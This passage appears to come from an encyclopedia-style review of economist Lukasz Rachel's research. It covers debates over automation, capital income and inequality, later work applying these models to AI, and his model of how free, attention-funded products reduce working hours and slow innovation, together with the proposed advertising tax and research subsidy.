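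Economists also dispute whether the growth in top incomes came from capital. Many American business owners run S-corporations, whose profits are taxed as the owners' personal income. Smith, Yagan, Zidar and Zwick argued in 2019 that 75% of these profits are pay for the owners' work. In tax data, capital accounts for about 60% of the growth in the incomes of the top 0.1% between 1980 and 2012, but only 30% if those profits count as labour income. In a broader dataset that also estimates untaxed income, how the profits are classified makes little difference, and capital's contribution at the very top is as high as 70%. Even at 30%, capital's role would be substantial. But wages contributed more to top incomes in the data than in the model, which Moll and colleagues take as a sign that other technologies favoured highly paid workers.

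I think the most serious objection to the theory concerns saving. Ludwig Straub has argued that people with permanently higher incomes save a larger share of their income. Automation that moves income towards such people would then increase the supply of capital as well as the demand for it, so the return would rise by less or even fall. Rachel and Thomas Smith used the same idea when they counted inequality among the causes of low interest rates. *Uneven Growth* assumes that all households save by the same rule, so the distribution of income can't affect total saving in its model. Moll and colleagues reply that the effect on inequality still depends on whether rich households' wealth ends up growing faster. They are right, but whether it does is an empirical question.

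Rachel had also been working on a model in which automation makes people save more, and so lowers the interest rate. It began as a thesis chapter and grew into a project called "Automation, Unemployment and Inequality", which was still in progress in October 2020, according to Rachel's CV. In that version, automation lowers unemployment at first, and a lower interest rate encourages further automation most strongly in economies that are already highly automated. No published version seems to have followed. Both models could be right if automation lowers safe rates while raising the return on risky capital, but neither paper combines the two mechanisms.

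Moll and colleagues also cite evidence from outside the United States. Top inequality rose with the net capital share in a panel of countries and during the British industrial revolution. These correlations fit the theory, but other explanations of rising inequality could produce them too.

### Use in research on AI

*Uneven Growth* is about the automation of routine jobs since 1980, but economists and policy researchers now cite it in work on AI, including the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

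The closest successor to Moll and colleagues' model is *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a simulation by Leonard Wossnig, a computer scientist at UCL. Wossnig keeps the idea that inequality arises from random gains and losses of wealth, but gives some households persistently higher returns, one of the changes Moll and colleagues suggested for making inequality move faster. He also drops their assumption of a closed economy. If foreign companies own the AI, much of the profit leaves the country as licence fees, and a wealth tax on residents can't reach it. Returns may therefore rise without making the country's own investors richer.

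In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when the income from machines and AI will be enough to pay for further automation without any saving by workers. In *Uneven Growth*, by contrast, every fortune starts with someone's wages. Edhan and Hellman assume that each type of income has a fixed saving rate, so if the owners of AI save enough, a shift in income towards them can keep automation going even when it lowers output. They also discuss a 2026 model by Ricardo Caballero in which saving depends on wealth and a shift towards capital income can sustain itself. This is close to Straub's objection that if AI makes the rich richer and they save more, capital could become plentiful enough to hold returns down.

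The strongest disagreement is about wages. In *Uneven Growth*, the average wage stagnates. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, instead estimate that a lower labour share would raise the average wage in all twelve rich countries they study, because output would grow enough to more than offset workers' smaller share of it. They attribute about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share.

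Much of the difference comes from the size of the productivity gain in each paper. Moll and colleagues derive a small gain from the cost savings on each automated task. In Autor and Kausik's equation, the gain depends on the logarithm of capital per hour worked, so it changes if we measure capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars. I am therefore cautious about their estimate. They are right, though, that a falling labour share doesn't by itself show that wages have fallen. They agree that a falling labour share makes income and wealth more unequal, since few people own much capital.

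In the most extreme scenario that Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) consider in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, AI adds one percentage point to annual productivity growth and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of the population. They assume this split to study its effect on the federal budget, so the scenario isn't evidence that returns will behave as Moll and colleagues predict.

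Rachel has written that AI could raise the neutral real rate, but he doesn't seem to have said publicly how AI would affect inequality.

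## Whether free, attention-funded products crowd out other innovation

The makers of free apps, television channels and social media sites make money by selling their users' attention to advertisers, rather than by selling the product itself as most inventors do. In *Leisure-Enhancing Technological Change*, Rachel (2020) calls such products leisure-enhancing technologies and argues that they slow innovation in the rest of the economy. Unlike automation, which lets machines do people's work, these technologies make leisure more attractive relative to work.

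Rachel developed the idea during his doctorate, partly in his year at Harvard, and it became his job-market paper. He was still presenting the paper in October 2026, and it remains unpublished. The *Journal of Political Economy* gave it a "reject and resubmit", meaning the journal rejected it but would consider a substantially new version.

### From free products to slower growth

Rachel calls the companies that supply free products "platforms". They hire workers to create these products, and people see advertisements while they watch or browse. The advertisements make certain brands more familiar and attractive. Rachel calls this effect "brand equity", and platforms sell it to ordinary firms.

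In the 2020 calibration, one of those firms would sell about 5% more if it doubled its brand equity while its rivals did nothing. But the rivals advertise too, so no firm gains sales and they all pay the platforms. The profit from each ordinary product falls by about 4%, which makes inventing new ones less worthwhile.

Better free products also make an extra hour of leisure more enjoyable, so people work less. In the November 2022 version, Rachel (2022) illustrates this with a simple formula for a household's wellbeing at each moment:

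u = log c + M^ζ (1 − h)

- c is consumption of ordinary goods and services.
- M is the range of free products.
- h is the share of available time spent working, so 1 − h is leisure.
- ζ measures how strongly better free products raise the value of leisure time.

Once M is large enough, each 1% increase in M cuts working hours by ζ%. Rachel sets ζ at 0.33. In the long run, M grows by 1.2% a year, so hours fall by 0.4% a year.

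Shorter hours then slow productivity, because new ideas take people's time and get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Steady progress therefore needs a growing amount of research time:

productivity growth = (population growth + growth in hours) / (1 − φ)

φ measures how much existing knowledge helps researchers make new discoveries. Rachel sets it at 0.5 and population growth at 1%. If hours worked are constant, productivity grows by 2% a year. If hours fall by 0.4% a year, productivity grows by only 1.2% and consumption per person by 0.8%.

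Platforms also hire people who would otherwise have worked on ordinary products. This direct crowding out is small in the November 2022 version, where the formulas imply that platforms eventually employ only about 4% of researchers. This hiring lowers the level of productivity but doesn't change its long-run growth rate, so the permanent slowdown comes entirely from shorter working hours.

### Why a small sector can have large effects

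A platform must pay to create a product before anyone uses it, but extra users cost it almost nothing. It therefore needs an economy large enough to buy plenty of advertising. Households won't give up working time until there are enough good things to watch or browse. In the model, no platforms exist until the economy reaches a certain size. Rachel's 2019 VoxEU column, *Leisure-enhancing technological change*, describes their arrival as a natural part of growth once both sides of the market are big enough.

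In Rachel's theory, the amount of free entertainment depends on the total size of the economy, so a rich country with few people may have less of it than a somewhat poorer one with many. Rachel checks this by counting television channels across countries. Total GDP accounts for nearly 70% of the variation and predicts the number of channels better than population or income per person. This fits the theory, but large markets also support more variety in many other products, and his count includes state-run channels.

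Unlike a sandwich, which feeds one person, a television programme can occupy ten million people at once. If an hour-long programme costs $1 million, it captures an hour of their time for 10 cents per viewer. A sector that costs about 1% of GDP to run could therefore change how a whole population spends its day.

It also means that the cost of free products is a poor measure of their value to users. National statisticians treat platforms as advertising agencies and leave the free products out of GDP. Including them at cost would hardly change measured growth, so Rachel rejects the idea that this omission explains the productivity slowdown. In his model, valuing the time people spend on them at their hourly wage would add about 0.4 percentage points a year to measured growth.

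### Hours, screen time and free content

Rachel collected the following data over several versions of the paper, beginning with Rachel (2019), in *Leisure-enhancing technological change*.

| Measure | Figure | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly working hours in rich countries, 1950–2000 | Down by about 7 hours | Covers full-time production workers outside farming |
| US television viewing by the mid-1960s | About 1.5 hours a day | An average across the population |
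| US smartphone use | Over 3 hours a day, more than four times the level seven years earlier | Can overlap with other media use or with work |
| Social media use worldwide, 2020 | Over 2 hours a day for nearly 4 billion users | Based on surveys |
| Free, ad-funded content in the US | About 1% of GDP for much of the past century | Counts production costs only |
| Leisure industries' share of research spending, 2005–2014 | More than doubled | Includes telecommunications and computer programming |

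More screen time doesn't necessarily mean less work, since people may watch television instead of reading. Scott Wallsten estimated in 2013 that each minute online is associated with about 20 seconds less work, so most of the time comes from other activities. A study of 653 Americans in 2014 found that they used their phones for about an hour and a half a day, spread evenly through the day. This suggests that some leisure now takes place during working hours and would not be counted in official figures.

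Rachel starts his simulation in 1950, when television was spreading through American homes. In the November 2022 version, free products explain about half of the slowdown in productivity growth since then, or 0.8 percentage points. But he chose the parameter ζ to reproduce the long-run fall in hours worked of 0.4% a year, which assumes that free products caused all of that fall.

The years before 1950 are a bigger problem for the model. It assumes that working hours are constant until platforms appear, but actual hours had already fallen a long way as the five-day week became normal. Rachel cites an estimate by Guillaume Vandenbroucke that leisure technology explains only about 7% of the change in time use between 1900 and 1950. By the formula above, falling hours slow productivity growth only if the decline speeds up, so they can't explain a later slowdown if hours fell just as fast before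 television. The model also predicts a decline in the share of resources going to research, but Rachel acknowledges that this share has risen for decades.

### How the conclusion changed

In 2019 Rachel found two flaws with opposite effects in the market for free products. Platforms earn money from advertisers and ignore how much users enjoy the products, so they create too few. But people who take more leisure ignore the effect on future productivity, which suggests that there are too many products. He did not say which flaw was larger.

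The 2020 version concluded that free products leave society worse off. When platforms first appear, people get most of their wellbeing from ordinary consumption, so they lose more from slower consumption growth than they gain from better leisure. For more than 300 years in the simulations, wellbeing grows more slowly than it did before.

Rachel (March 2022) still reached this conclusion, but showed how much it depends on the link between working hours and innovation. If productivity grew at the same rate however much people worked, the gain from free products would always exceed the loss.

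By November Rachel had removed the claim of a net loss from the abstract. He now focused on whether the market supplies the right amount of leisure innovation, and found that it probably supplies too little. It supplies too much only if users place very little value on additional products. He added a caveat, relevant to today's platforms, that a product sold to advertisers in many countries earns more, which could draw more research into leisure than his single-country model allows.

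The latest conclusion, given in RFBerlin's announcement of his October 2026 seminar, *Lukasz Rachel (University College London)*, is that there is too little leisure innovation and an even greater shortage of ordinary innovation. On this account, the attention economy has grown since 2000 largely at the expense of ordinary innovation, which has lowered welfare even though it brought leisure innovation closer to the right level.

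Producing more of something scarce can make people worse off if it displaces something more valuable. Suppose an extra research team would create benefits worth 2 if it worked on leisure products and 3 if it worked on ordinary ones. Society would benefit from more teams of either kind, but loses 1 whenever a team switches from ordinary products to leisure. The 2026 result also has a narrower scope, covering the growth of the attention economy since 2000, while the 2020 version compared the whole period after 1950 with a world that had no such products.

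Greenwood, Ma and Yorukoglu (2021) agree that the market provides too little free media, but find that digital advertising has raised welfare significantly. Their result probably differs from that of Rachel's March 2022 model because his model includes damage to other innovation. Without that damage, his model would also show a gain. The effect on ordinary research is therefore the most important thing to measure, but so far the evidence for it is mostly indirect.

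### Taxing advertising and subsidising research

Rachel proposes taxing advertising revenue and subsidizing all research. In his 2026 calibration, the two policies together raise welfare by over 3%.

The package needs both the tax and the subsidy because there is too little research overall and too much of it goes into leisure. A tax on its own would push researchers towards ordinary products, but it would also shrink leisure innovation, which is already too scarce. A subsidy on its own would encourage both kinds of innovation but do less to correct the balance between them. When the two are combined, the subsidy makes up for some of the revenue that platforms lose to the tax. Officials wouldn't have to decide which projects count as leisure, because the subsidy covers all projects.

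The November 2022 version also considers subscriptions. In a simplified economy without growth, platforms create the right amount if they charge users directly, cannot sell advertising and can stop others from copying their products, and if ordinary firms have no market power. These conditions are demanding, and subscriptions do not address the effect of leisure on future productivity.

Others have proposed similar taxes. In *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* (2024), Acemoglu and Johnson call for a high flat tax on digital advertising revenue above a low threshold. They would tax revenue rather than profits because multinationals can too easily avoid a profit tax. (Johnson is Rachel's co-author on the oil price cap.) *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (2025) argues for taxing the capture of attention itself.

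The right size of the tax depends on whether people benefit from the products they use. Rachel assumes they do, although he cites research linking heavy social media use to anxiety, depression and poor sleep. In 2020 he noted that allowing for addiction would strengthen his finding of a net loss. Allowing for addiction would also weaken the newer claim that there is too little leisure innovation, and therefore the case for subsidising platforms' research.

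### Other reasons for shorter hours and slower productivity

The traditional explanation for shorter hours is that people take more leisure as they get richer. But people with higher wages also give up more pay for each hour of leisure, so the income effect has to outweigh this substitution effect, as it does in a model by Timo Boppart and Per Krusell. Rachel assumes that the two effects cancel out exactly, which isolates the effect of free products but also rules out the main rival explanation from the start. The longer history supports that explanation, since Americans in 1900 worked about 50% more than today's 2,000 hours a year, and much of the decline came before television.

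In *Cheap Thrills* (2020), Alexandr Kopytov, Nikolai Roussanov and Mathieu Taschereau-Dumouchel point instead to the falling price of recreation goods. Their explanation is harder to separate from Rachel's, because people need recreation goods such as televisions and phones to use free products.

The best evidence would come from places with similar incomes and device prices that got new free media at different times. If Rachel is right, working hours should fall first where the media arrive first. Studies of American television and German broadband come close to this comparison, and he cites them as evidence that new media increased leisure time. To support his full argument, they would also need to show that the extra leisure replaced work and that local innovation slowed.

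Researchers could also use time diaries to study free media. *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (2021), by Mark Aguiar and three co-authors, uses them to estimate how much computer games have improved, and then examines whether better games made work less attractive. In the United States, poorer people have increased their leisure by more than the rich, which is hard to explain if people take more leisure simply because their incomes rise. Rachel thinks free products may help explain the difference, but low wage growth also gives people less reason to work.

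Slow productivity growth has competing explanations. Nicholas Bloom and co-authors found that research produces less per researcher than it used to, which could slow growth even without free products. Rachel builds this decline into his model, so he needs evidence that free products made the slowdown worse. Erik Brynjolfsson and others think that digital technology takes time to raise productivity. If they are right, productivity growth could recover while screen time stays high, which would be hard to reconcile with Rachel's model unless something else raised the amount or success of research.
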